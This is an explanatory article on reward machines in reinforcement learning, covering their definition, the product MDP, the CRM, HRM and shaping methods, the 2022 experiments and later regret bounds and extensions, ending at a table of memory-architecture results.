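# Reward machines: specifying reinforcement-learning tasks through named events

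## What is a reward machine?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent. At every step it reads the named events that just occurred, such as "has the coffee" or "broke a decoration", changes state if those events trigger a transition, and outputs a reward. The agent can see the machine's states, the events that lead from one to another, and the reward for each step, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it sees only the reward it receives.

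Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wanted a way to specify tasks with ordered steps, conditions and loops, and they wanted the agent to learn such tasks from less experience by using the structure of the reward.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment that it does not know in advance, and finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩:

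- S is the set of environment states and A the set of actions.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that single step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number of at most 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present step alone, and on nothing that happened before it.

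A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fifth step adds 0.9⁴, about 0.66, to the return, so the return is higher when the agent reaches the reward sooner.

Many learning methods go through the Q-function: q(s, a) is the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

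q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q∗(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that knew q∗ would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates q∗ from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate a little towards what the step has just revealed:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ].

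The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value estimate. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair and tries every pair indefinitely.

The update uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, which means it can learn about one way of behaving from steps the agent took while behaving in another.

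All of this assumes that the agent sees the full state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image of one room, and may have to remember earlier observations to act well.

### Why the current step is not enough

The standard example is the office gridworld, a small map where the agent moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. Some squares have a coffee machine, one has the mail and one is the office. Others have decorations, which break if the agent steps on them, and four squares are marked A, B, C and D. The environment state is the square the agent is on. The task is to get coffee and bring it to the office without breaking a decoration.

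No reward of the form r(s, a, s′) can express this. Suppose the agent enters the office from the square to its left. The old square, the action and the new square are the same whether or not the agent passed the coffee machine on the way, so the function must return the same reward for a delivery and for an empty-handed visit. The reward the designer wants is non-Markovian because it depends on the history.

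Splitting the reward into parts does not help. Suppose the coffee square and the office each earn 1, the episode ends at the office, and γ = 0.9. An agent that repeatedly steps off the coffee square and back on collects 1 every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, counted from the first cup. Fetching one cup and walking to the office is worth less than 2, so the best policy is to keep returning to the coffee square.

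Subtracting a penalty for each bad square does not reliably enforce the ban on broken decorations either. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which this approach fails. An agent wants to maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it enters a bad state and stays there forever. The second action is always the right one, because the first never succeeds.

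Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and γ = 0.8. The brief contact then has a penalty of r. Being stuck has a total discounted penalty of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so the risky action has an expected penalty of 5pr. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. From p = 0.2 upwards, the risky action's expected penalty is at least as large as that of the certain contact, so no positive r works. This happens because the penalty counts every visit to a bad state, while the task depends only on whether one has occurred. One bit of memory that records whether a bad state has already occurred solves the problem.

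Programmers tend to handle this problem by putting the memory in the reward code. In the lecture slides *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, McIlraith (2021) shows a short Python function for the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order. A global variable, `count`, starts at 0 and goes up by one each time the agent reaches the next letter in the sequence. When the agent reaches D with `count` at 3, the function returns 1 and resets `count`. Beside the code, McIlraith draws a reward machine with four states, one for each value of `count`.

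### The definition

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states and is in exactly one of them at a time. Its current state and input determine its next state. A reward machine's input is a set of propositions, which are named events or properties that are either true or false at a given step. The office gridworld has eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D.

The definition below comes from the longer journal treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022. Given a set of propositions P, environment states S and actions A, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

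- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ in U is the initial one.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. It may be empty, which gives a task that never ends.
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. From the present machine state and the set of true propositions it gives the next machine state. (2^P is the set of all subsets of P.)
- δᵣ: U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the reward function of the machine. It assigns to each machine state an ordinary Markovian reward function.

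The last item, δᵣ, outputs a function rather than a number. While the machine is in state u, the function δᵣ(u) scores whatever the agent does in the environment. This matters when part of the reward varies continuously. In one of the journal paper's test tasks, a simulated running robot receives a small penalty at every step that grows with the square of the forces it applies to its joints. A finite list of numbers could not represent that penalty.

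Most examples need only the simple reward machine, whose reward function δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ outputs a number that depends on the machine state and the true propositions. The coffee task is of this kind. Its machine has two ordinary states, u₀ ("no coffee yet") and u₁ ("has coffee"), and these transitions:

| From | Condition | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
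| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |

Eight propositions have 256 subsets, so a full listing of δᵤ for two states would have 512 entries. The logical conditions reduce that to six lines. In each state, every subset satisfies exactly one condition, so the next state is always determined.

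Small differences in the conditions can change the task. In the 2018 drawing of the same machine, the condition on the edge that earns the reward is only "office", so an agent that broke a decoration at the moment of delivery would still receive a reward of 1. The two versions define the same task on this map because no square is both an office and a decoration, but they might differ on other maps.

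### The labelling function

The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P turns events in the environment into the sets of propositions that the machine takes as input. After a step from s to s′ by action a, L(s, a, s′) is the set of propositions that are now true. In the gridworld, L looks up the square the agent has stepped onto on the map. A coffee square gives {coffee}, and an unmarked square gives the empty set. The machine then moves from state u to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives its reward.

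The definition assumes that the propositions are already grounded, meaning that someone has tied each symbol to the situations in which it is true. The tuple does not specify how a robot with a camera would detect that it has the coffee. Grounding is easy on a hand-made map, since the person who draws the map also writes the labels, but it may be the hardest part of the job for a physical robot.

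Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors behind the labelling function work perfectly, which they call unrealistic for many real-world problems. They write that if a detector is known to fail with a certain probability, it is unclear what the next machine state should be. In the coffee task, if the detector misses the cup, the machine stays in u₀ and a correct delivery earns nothing, while if it reports a cup that is not there, the agent can earn 1 by walking to the office empty-handed. McIlraith mentions that a system could conceivably learn the vocabulary instead of getting it from hand-built detectors, and later researchers have tried to learn groundings from pixels and sensor readings.

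### Two episodes with the coffee machine

The table follows the machine through one successful and one failed episode, with correct labels throughout.

| Episode | Step | The agent enters | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | an empty square | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | 2 | the coffee square | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | 3 | an empty square | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
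| | 4 | an empty square | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| | 5 | the office | office | u₁ → end | 1 |
| Failure | 1 | the office | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | 2 | an empty square | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | 3 | the coffee square | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | 4 | a square with a decoration | decoration | u₁ → end | 0 |

The agent enters the office in both episodes, and the label is the same. The visit earns 1 in the first episode because the machine is in u₁, and 0 in the second because the machine is still in u₀. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from the start is about 0.66 for the successful episode and 0 for the failed one.

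The label trace is the column of true propositions, read from top to bottom within an episode. The machine state depends only on this trace, so two journeys over different squares leave the machine in the same state if they produce the same labels in the same order.

### The product MDP

The rewards in the table are non-Markovian if one looks only at squares. They become Markovian again once the state includes the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues build an ordinary MDP, here called the product MDP, whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities, as long as the task has not ended, are

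p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

So the environment state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the machine state then updates deterministically. The reward is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), or 0 once the machine has reached a terminal state. Any policy for the product MDP earns the same expected discounted return in the original problem, and vice versa.

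The next environment state depends on s and a. The reward depends on u and on the labels, which come from the environment step. Earlier events in the episode affect both only through s and u, so an optimal policy of the form π(a | s, u) does as well as one that remembers the whole history.

A policy based only on the agent's square would perform much worse than one that also uses the reward machine's state, u. In a corridor with the coffee machine at the left end and the office at the right, an agent on a middle square should go left in u₀ and right in u₁, but a policy based only on the square has to treat the two cases alike. The problem is partially observable for an agent that observes only its square, because u is hidden from it. An agent that has the reward machine and correct labels can work out u at every step.

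Ordinary Q-learning then runs on pairs:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ].

Including the machine's state makes the table larger. A map of 100 squares with four actions needs 400 entries, and the two ordinary states of the coffee task's reward machine double that to 800. A machine with fifty such states would need 20,000.

A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Machines with more states can also express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite number of regular expressions, which are the patterns a finite-state machine can recognise. Reward machines cannot express rewards that require counting without an upper limit.

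### Where the idea came from

Both the problem and the coffee example are older than the name "reward machine". *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) described an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it earlier. The paper expressed such rewards as formulas in a temporal logic that refers to the past. One formula rewards only the first delivery after a request.

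They knew that adding variables to the state could repair the problem, but noted that finding a good set by hand takes considerable cleverness. So they gave an algorithm that does it automatically. It attaches to each state a formula that summarises the relevant past, producing an equivalent MDP that standard methods can solve. In one example, the reward is due whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. With P and Q as the only propositions, there are four basic states, and the expanded process needs twelve. In the worst case, the expansion is exponential in the length of the formulas. This is sometimes unavoidable, because knowing at every step whether P was true n steps ago requires remembering n bits.

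This is an earlier form of the product MDP. But Bacchus and colleagues worked on planning, where the transition probabilities are known and only computation remains. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover the probabilities.

Sustained work on temporal logic in reinforcement learning began some twenty years later. Littman and colleagues proposed treating the reward function as a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy, and they wanted a language in which one program would work for many environments. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) scored how clearly a robot's trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, and used the score to teach a Baxter robot to place toast. Because the score depends on the whole trajectory, the reward arrives only at the end. Another popular approach was to translate the formula into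 a finite-state machine, reward the agent when the machine reached an accepting state, and run a standard algorithm on the product of the machine and the environment.

By 2018, researchers already had the automaton and the product construction. Toro Icarte and colleagues specified rewards directly with the machine, which can give different amounts of reward for different behaviour, whereas a translated formula usually distinguishes only success from failure. They also gave the learning algorithm access to the machine's internal structure.

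The journal version revises the 2018 definition. Each machine state now has one reward function, instead of each transition having its own, which is simpler and equally expressive. The new definition also includes terminal states, whereas the 2018 coffee example used ordinary states from which no further reward could come. The labelling function now takes the whole step as input instead of only the state that the agent reached. The journal paper also adds single-task experiments, because the 2018 experiments all trained on several tasks together and some readers concluded that the method worked only in that setting.

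### Why let the agent see the reward function?

An agent cannot sense reward directly, so somebody has to program the reward function, even when the agent is a robot in the real world. It makes sense to treat the transition probabilities as unknown, since they often are, but the programmer has the code for the reward function. Reinforcement learning conventionally hides that code from the agent, which receives the reward for each step but cannot see how it was computed. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw little reason to hide the code and proposed writing it in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

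The argument is convincing for hand-written rewards. It is weaker when the reward comes from demonstrations or from people comparing pairs of trajectories, because there may be no readable code to show. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat these methods as alternatives and suggest a mixture, in which a person draws the machine's graph and an algorithm infers the rewards for each state from demonstrations.

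A visible reward function can still be incorrect. The coffee reward machine above has no proposition for spilled coffee, so an agent that spills half the cup on its way still earns 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines in general do not solve this problem, though they may make behaviour that extends over time easier to specify.

Before its first move, the agent can tell that the task has two stages and that the route to the office, which earns no reward in the first stage, is worth learning for the second. Without the reward machine, it would have to work this out from a long run of zero rewards.

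## How does an agent learn faster when it can read the machine?

Toro Icarte and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP as their baseline. It converges to an optimal policy but doesn't use the machine's structure. Each step updates a Q-value only for the machine state the agent was in, so the agent has to learn every route again for each machine state. If it wanders near the office before finding the coffee, it learns nothing about how to reach the office once it has the coffee and needs to go there.

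Three proposed methods use the reward machine's structure to help the agent learn faster. The first relabels each step for every machine state, the second learns a separate sub-policy for each machine transition, and the third adds intermediate rewards computed from the machine.

### Counterfactual experiences (CRM)

The probability p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on the machine state. If a step to the right takes the agent into the office, it does so whether or not the agent has coffee. The machine state affects only the reward and the next machine state, and an agent that has δᵤ and δᵣ can compute both for machine states it was never in.

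CRM, short for counterfactual experiences for reward machines, does this after every step. When action a has taken the agent from s to s′, the algorithm goes through every machine state ū in U and

1. looks up the next machine state, ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′));
2. computes the reward, r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′);
3. updates q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ], without the max term if the step ends the episode or ū′ is terminal.

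Suppose an agent walks into the office empty-handed, with all estimates at 0 and α = 0.5. Plain Q-learning updates the entry for u₀ with a reward of 0, so nothing changes. CRM also updates the entry for u₁, where the same step would have completed the delivery and earned 1, so that entry rises from 0 to 0.5. As the agent moves around the area, the values for u₁ spread to the neighbouring squares. By the time it finds the coffee machine, it may already have learned the way to the office.

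Each real step therefore gives |U| training examples. The learner has to be off-policy because the agent chose its action for the machine state it was actually in. Adding CRM to tabular Q-learning takes two extra lines of pseudocode. The standard convergence proof still applies because the next environment state in every counterfactual example comes from the correct distribution, p(s′ | s, a).

The argument fails if the agent cannot see the full environment state. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that an observed step may then be possible in one machine state but impossible in another, so copying it from one to the other biases the estimates. Suppose a button opens a door. The machine records whether the agent has pressed the button, but the agent's observation does not show whether the door is open. The agent can walk through the doorway only after pressing the button. If CRM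 copies that step to the "not pressed" state, the agent learns that it can walk through a closed door.

### QRM, the 2018 version

The 2018 paper used the same idea under the name Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ], with u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

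QRM and CRM do exactly the same computation when they use tables, but they differ when neural networks replace the tables. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates q with a neural network and trains it on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. CRM needs only one network, which takes the machine state as an additional input, and it adds the counterfactual examples to the buffer with the real ones. QRM needs a network for every machine state, which is harder to implement. Toro Icarte and colleagues also say it is unclear how to combine QRM with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method for continuous actions such as joint forces.

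### One sub-policy for each transition (HRM)

Hierarchical learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task into options, which are sub-policies with a set of states where they may start and a rule for when they stop. For every pair of connected machine states ⟨u, v⟩, HRM creates an option trained to move the machine from u to v. The option can start whenever the machine is in u, and it stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends.

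The reward machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office, collected in either order, gives nine options. Five move the machine to a new state, for example by getting the mail before the coffee, and four leave it in the same state. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues dropped the options that leave the state unchanged and those that end in a broken decoration, because no good policy would need them.

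The option ⟨u, v⟩ trains on its own reward for each step:

- δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to v;
- δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + r⁻ if the step moves the machine from u to some third state;
- δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) otherwise.

The designer chooses the bonus r⁺ and the penalty r⁻. In the gridworld experiments they were 1 and 0, so reaching the wrong machine state carried no extra penalty. (The printed formula, unlike the accompanying text and the rule above, also applies r⁻ while the machine stays in u, but this makes no difference when r⁻ is 0.) Every real step updates every option, using counterfactual machine states as in CRM.

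A higher policy chooses which option to run. If an option starts in ⟨s, u⟩, runs for k steps with rewards r₁ to r_k from the reward machine, and stops in ⟨s′, u′⟩, the update is

q(s, u, v) ← q(s, u, v) + α · [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ · max q(s′, u′, v′) − q(s, u, v) ].

The higher policy makes far fewer decisions than a policy over single moves, and each option has a nearby goal. But HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy even when it stores its values in tables. For example, the option for fetching coffee earns its bonus for reaching a coffee machine, so it learns to go to the nearest one, regardless of where the office is.

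Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 for reaching coffee, the option's value is 0.9² = 0.81 for the near machine and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the far one, so the option learns to go to the near machine. But the whole delivery takes 13 steps through the near machine, for a return of about 0.28, and only 7 through the far one, for a return of about 0.53. The higher policy cannot correct the mistake because the reward machine has only one transition for getting coffee, and therefore only one option. HRM settles on the longer route in the office gridworld, which has two coffee stations.

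### Automated reward shaping

In the coffee task the agent earns nothing until it delivers. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, with the risk that the agent starts to pursue the additions instead of the task. A 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell gives a safe form. Choose any function Φ over states, called a potential, and replace the reward r by

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

The set of optimal policies stays the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone, by treating it as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any set of propositions true at will. Value iteration then finds the value of each machine state. It starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats

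v(u) ← max over σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes, where σ ranges over sets of propositions. This works only for simple reward machines, since it uses no information about environment states or actions.

Terminal states have value 0. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, state u₁ has value v(u₁) = 1, because one step with "office" true earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. From u₀, the agent's best option is to make "coffee" true, which earns no reward and leads to u₁, so v(u₀) = 0.9 · 1 = 0.9.

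The paper sets the potential to the negative of these values, so Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. A step that leaves the machine in u₀ adds 0.9 · (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and fetching the coffee adds 0.9 · (−1) + 0.9 = 0. The table gives the additions in every case, both for this potential and for the opposite sign, Φ = v. "Waiting" covers every step that leaves the machine state unchanged, including a step towards the goal.

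| What happens | Machine state | Original reward | Added with Φ = −v | Added with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting without coffee | u₀ → u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| fetching coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waiting with coffee | u₁ → u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| delivering | u₁ → end | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| breaking a decoration without coffee | u₀ → end | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| breaking a decoration with coffee | u₁ → end | 0 | 1 | −1 |

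Some of this looks wrong. With the paper's sign the agent receives 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, and with the opposite sign a delivery earns a total of 0. Neither changes which policy is best, because the additions cancel over an episode. Written out with discounting, they are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

where Φₜ is the potential after t steps. Each γΦ₁, γ²Φ₂ and so on appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is −Φ₀, as the potential at the end is 0. So every episode that starts in u₀ gains 0.9 in total with the paper's sign and loses 0.9 with the other, whatever the agent does.

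The five-step delivery described earlier collects 0.09 + 0 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + 0.6561 = 0.9 in additions. The failed four-step episode, which ended on a decoration, also collects 0.9, so the successful episode is ahead by 0.66, as it was without shaping. This works only if all terminal states have the same potential, so a broken decoration cannot have a lower potential than a delivery.

A learning agent starts without these totals, so the sign can affect which actions it tries. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With the paper's sign, the first step that leaves the machine in u₀ gives a reward of 0.09, which raises the estimate for that action above those of the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it. If it steps on a decoration by accident, it immediately receives 0.9 and favors breaking decorations until the other estimates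 catch up. With the opposite sign, every uneventful step lowers the estimate for the action just taken, so the agent tries another, and breaking a decoration immediately gives a reward of −0.9.

The starting values matter as much as the sign. If q is the shaped estimate, q + Φ follows the update rule for the unshaped problem, so shaping in tabular Q-learning is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial estimates. The gridworld experiments started every estimate at 2, although no policy can earn more than 1 in the coffee task. With the paper's potential, this is equivalent to starting unshaped Q-learning at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. These estimates are much closer to the true values but still not below them, which may partly explain why shaping helped there.

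Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the shaped reward as an incentive to fetch coffee, since the agent earns 0.1 for each step it waits after getting the coffee and 0.09 for each step it waits before. The difference is 0.01 a step, and the agent earns less for the step that fetches the coffee than for a step spent waiting.

### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four domains by average reward per step. This measure penalizes slightly slow policies less than the discounted return they had used in 2018. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the slower one scores 0.96 on average reward per step. On discounted return, it scores 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

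In the office gridworld, the agent rotated through four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and was far ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM was faster at first but settled on worse policies. When the agent trained only on delivering both items, CRM's lead over Q-learning was smaller. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning but hurt HRM under most settings, and Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why.

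The crafting gridworld is a Minecraft-like world where the agent collects materials and makes objects. To make a bridge, for example, it gets iron and wood in either order and then uses a factory. The experiment used ten tasks and ten random maps, with six runs on each. The methods ranked in the same order as in the office world, but the gaps between them were much wider, and plain Q-learning made almost no progress.

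In the water world domain, coloured balls bounce around a box and the agent has to touch them in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the learners used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. CRM learned the best policies, both on ten tasks together and on the hardest order alone. In the multitask experiment, shaping made every method worse. QRM did about as well as CRM, but it used six-layer networks with 64 units per layer, while CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units.

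**HalfCheetah** is a simulated running robot with six joints, trained here with DDPG. In the lap task, it runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for force. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps on average over 20 runs, and HRM about 6. The HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached A or B and then overshot, because its option did not account for having to turn round. CRM learned to slow down beforehand. Plain DDPG on the product MDP was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

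Toro Icarte and colleagues designed another HalfCheetah task to favour HRM. The robot runs in one direction past B, C, D and E, and earns 1,000 when it reaches F. HRM performed best, reaching F in under 90 steps. CRM sometimes reached it in 120 but was unreliable. Relabelling helps when a step that earns nothing in the current machine state would have earned something in another. This happens constantly in the lap task, but in the run to F, no machine state gives the large reward until the robot gets there.

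These comparisons count environment steps, and CRM and HRM do much more computation per step. CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM one for each transition, and with several tasks they do so for the machines of all the tasks. The average running times were:

| Domain | Q-learning, DDQN or DDPG on the product MDP | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
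| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, run to F | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

On the ten crafting tasks, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline and HRM took 48 times as long. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much time and computation each environment step takes. A gridworld step takes very little of either, but on a physical robot or in a slow simulator, the extra updates may hardly matter. The updates can also run in parallel. In HalfCheetah, HRM was faster than the baseline.

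### How much can the structure save in theory?

Theorists measure learning speed by regret, which is how much less total reward an agent collects while learning than an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start. For reward machines, they study how fast regret grows with the number of machine states |U|.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, studied episodes of H steps and machines whose transitions may be random. In their warehouse example, the item is not ready 20 per cent of the time and the robot has to wait. The agent knows the machine, including its probabilities, but not the environment. After T total steps, a general-purpose algorithm on the product MDP cannot guarantee regret below the order of √(H|U||S||A|T), where |U| is the number of machine states. The regret bound for Lin and Zhang's algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, has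 a leading term of order √(H|S||A|T), ignoring logarithmic factors. This term does not depend on |U|, so with 50 machine states it is about seven times smaller.

The reason is the same as for CRM. The agent is uncertain only about how the environment moves, so a visit to a square gives information about that square for every machine state. UCBVI-PRM counts visits to environment states and actions, estimates p, and combines the estimate with the known machine. It then adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, based only on the uncertainty in p.

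The guarantee becomes tight only after a great many steps, because the bound has a further term of the order of H²|S|²|A|^(3/2), and the leading term dominates only once T reaches H³|S|³|A|². For a map of 100 squares with four actions and 20-step episodes, that is 128 billion steps. Lin and Zhang's experiments are more informative about small problems. In warehouses of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 squares, UCBVI-PRM had lower regret than the same kind of algorithm on the product MDP, and the margin grew with the size of the warehouse. They also tested it in RiverSwim, a chain of positions where the agent swims against a current. With 5 positions, it had no clear advantage over earlier reward-machine algorithms, but it had an advantage with 10 and a larger one with 15.

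Those earlier algorithms came from a 2023 paper by Bourel, Jonsson, Maillard and Talebi on deterministic machines. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, extended the work to random transitions whose probabilities the agent does not know, in tasks that run on without episodes. The agent can still see which state the machine is in. One version of their algorithm has regret of the order of

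D · √((|U|²E + |S|²|A|)T), against D · |U||S|√(|A|T) for a comparable algorithm on the product MDP.

Here E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state, and D is the diameter of the product MDP, the worst-case time to get from one state to another. With 10 machine states, 100 squares, four actions and E = 8, the factor in front of D√T is about 202 for the structured algorithm and 2,000 for the other. For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues replace D with a smaller quantity that takes the machine's connections into account, and in some problems it is smaller by a factor of |U|.

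None of these bounds covers neural networks, but they support the main claim behind CRM, that a larger machine does not necessarily require proportionally more experience.

### Hindsight experience replay and later relatives of CRM

CRM resembles hindsight experience replay (HER), a 2017 method for tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the agent fails, HER stores the episode again with the goal changed to a state the agent did reach, so the failure becomes a successful example for a different goal. CRM instead changes the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that CRM can handle tasks that HER cannot express, such as running laps or reaching a place while avoiding certain objects. However, HER's policies can generalise to goals the agent has not seen.

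The two methods can work together. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks as temporal formulas that include arithmetic, such as "come within distance r of point A, then of point B". The coordinates in the formula give HER the goals it needs, whereas a plain proposition like "at A" would leave them out. Their method copies each recorded trajectory once for every machine state and recomputes the rewards. It then adds a hindsight version of every copy, with the last state the agent visited as the goal. This produces 2|U| artificial trajectories for each recorded one, where |U| is the number of machine states.

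Olivieri and colleagues compared plain DDPG, CRM, HER, and CRM and HER combined on four tasks for a simulated car in a car park, with 20 runs each. Plain DDPG failed completely on the more complex tasks. CRM worked well with larger machines but helped little where the goal was hard to find, as in the HalfCheetah run to F. HER alone had mixed results. The combination was best or close to best on every task. According to the paper, it was the only method to learn a successful policy on the hardest task, although the same discussion lists that task among those where HER did well.

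Other researchers have extended the counterfactual idea to richer machines. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes a version of Q-learning for machines that can also count, in which each real step updates every non-terminal configuration the machine could have been in. *About Time* (2025) applies the idea to machines with clocks. The agent could have been at any clock reading and waited for any length of time, so there are too many alternatives to use them all. The algorithm uses only readings close to the real one, usually less than 5 units away, and delays that would have allowed a transition.

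In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) use variations of an ordinary reward function instead of a reward machine. They recompute the rewards of stored steps under each variation and train one agent that takes the choice of reward function as an input. They report that this also improves learning on the original reward, including in tasks with camera images. If so, part of the benefit of counterfactual rewards does not depend on a reward machine.

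All of these methods are off-policy. Many current learners, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are on-policy, which means that they learn only from what the present policy does. They cannot use counterfactual examples directly. If the agent steps towards the coffee machine in u₀, the policy for u₁ might hardly ever take that step, and would probably go somewhere else next. An on-policy version would have to correct for this difference, for instance by weighting each example by how likely the action was in the other machine state, but these weights can vary wildly over long episodes. Shaping avoids this problem because it changes only the reward.

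### When do intermediate rewards help?

Shaping helped Q-learning in the gridworlds but hurt in water world, even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in both. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) show how much the choice of intermediate reward can matter in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They trained PPO agents with several kinds of neural memory, with and without an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations new within the episode.

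In the MysteryPath task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to remember where it stepped off. The table gives success rates for three of the memory architectures, averaged over ten runs, first without and then with the E3B bonus.

| Reward | LSTM | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
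|---|---|---|---|
| only for reaching the goal | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.56 | 0.17 / 0.63 |
| also 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
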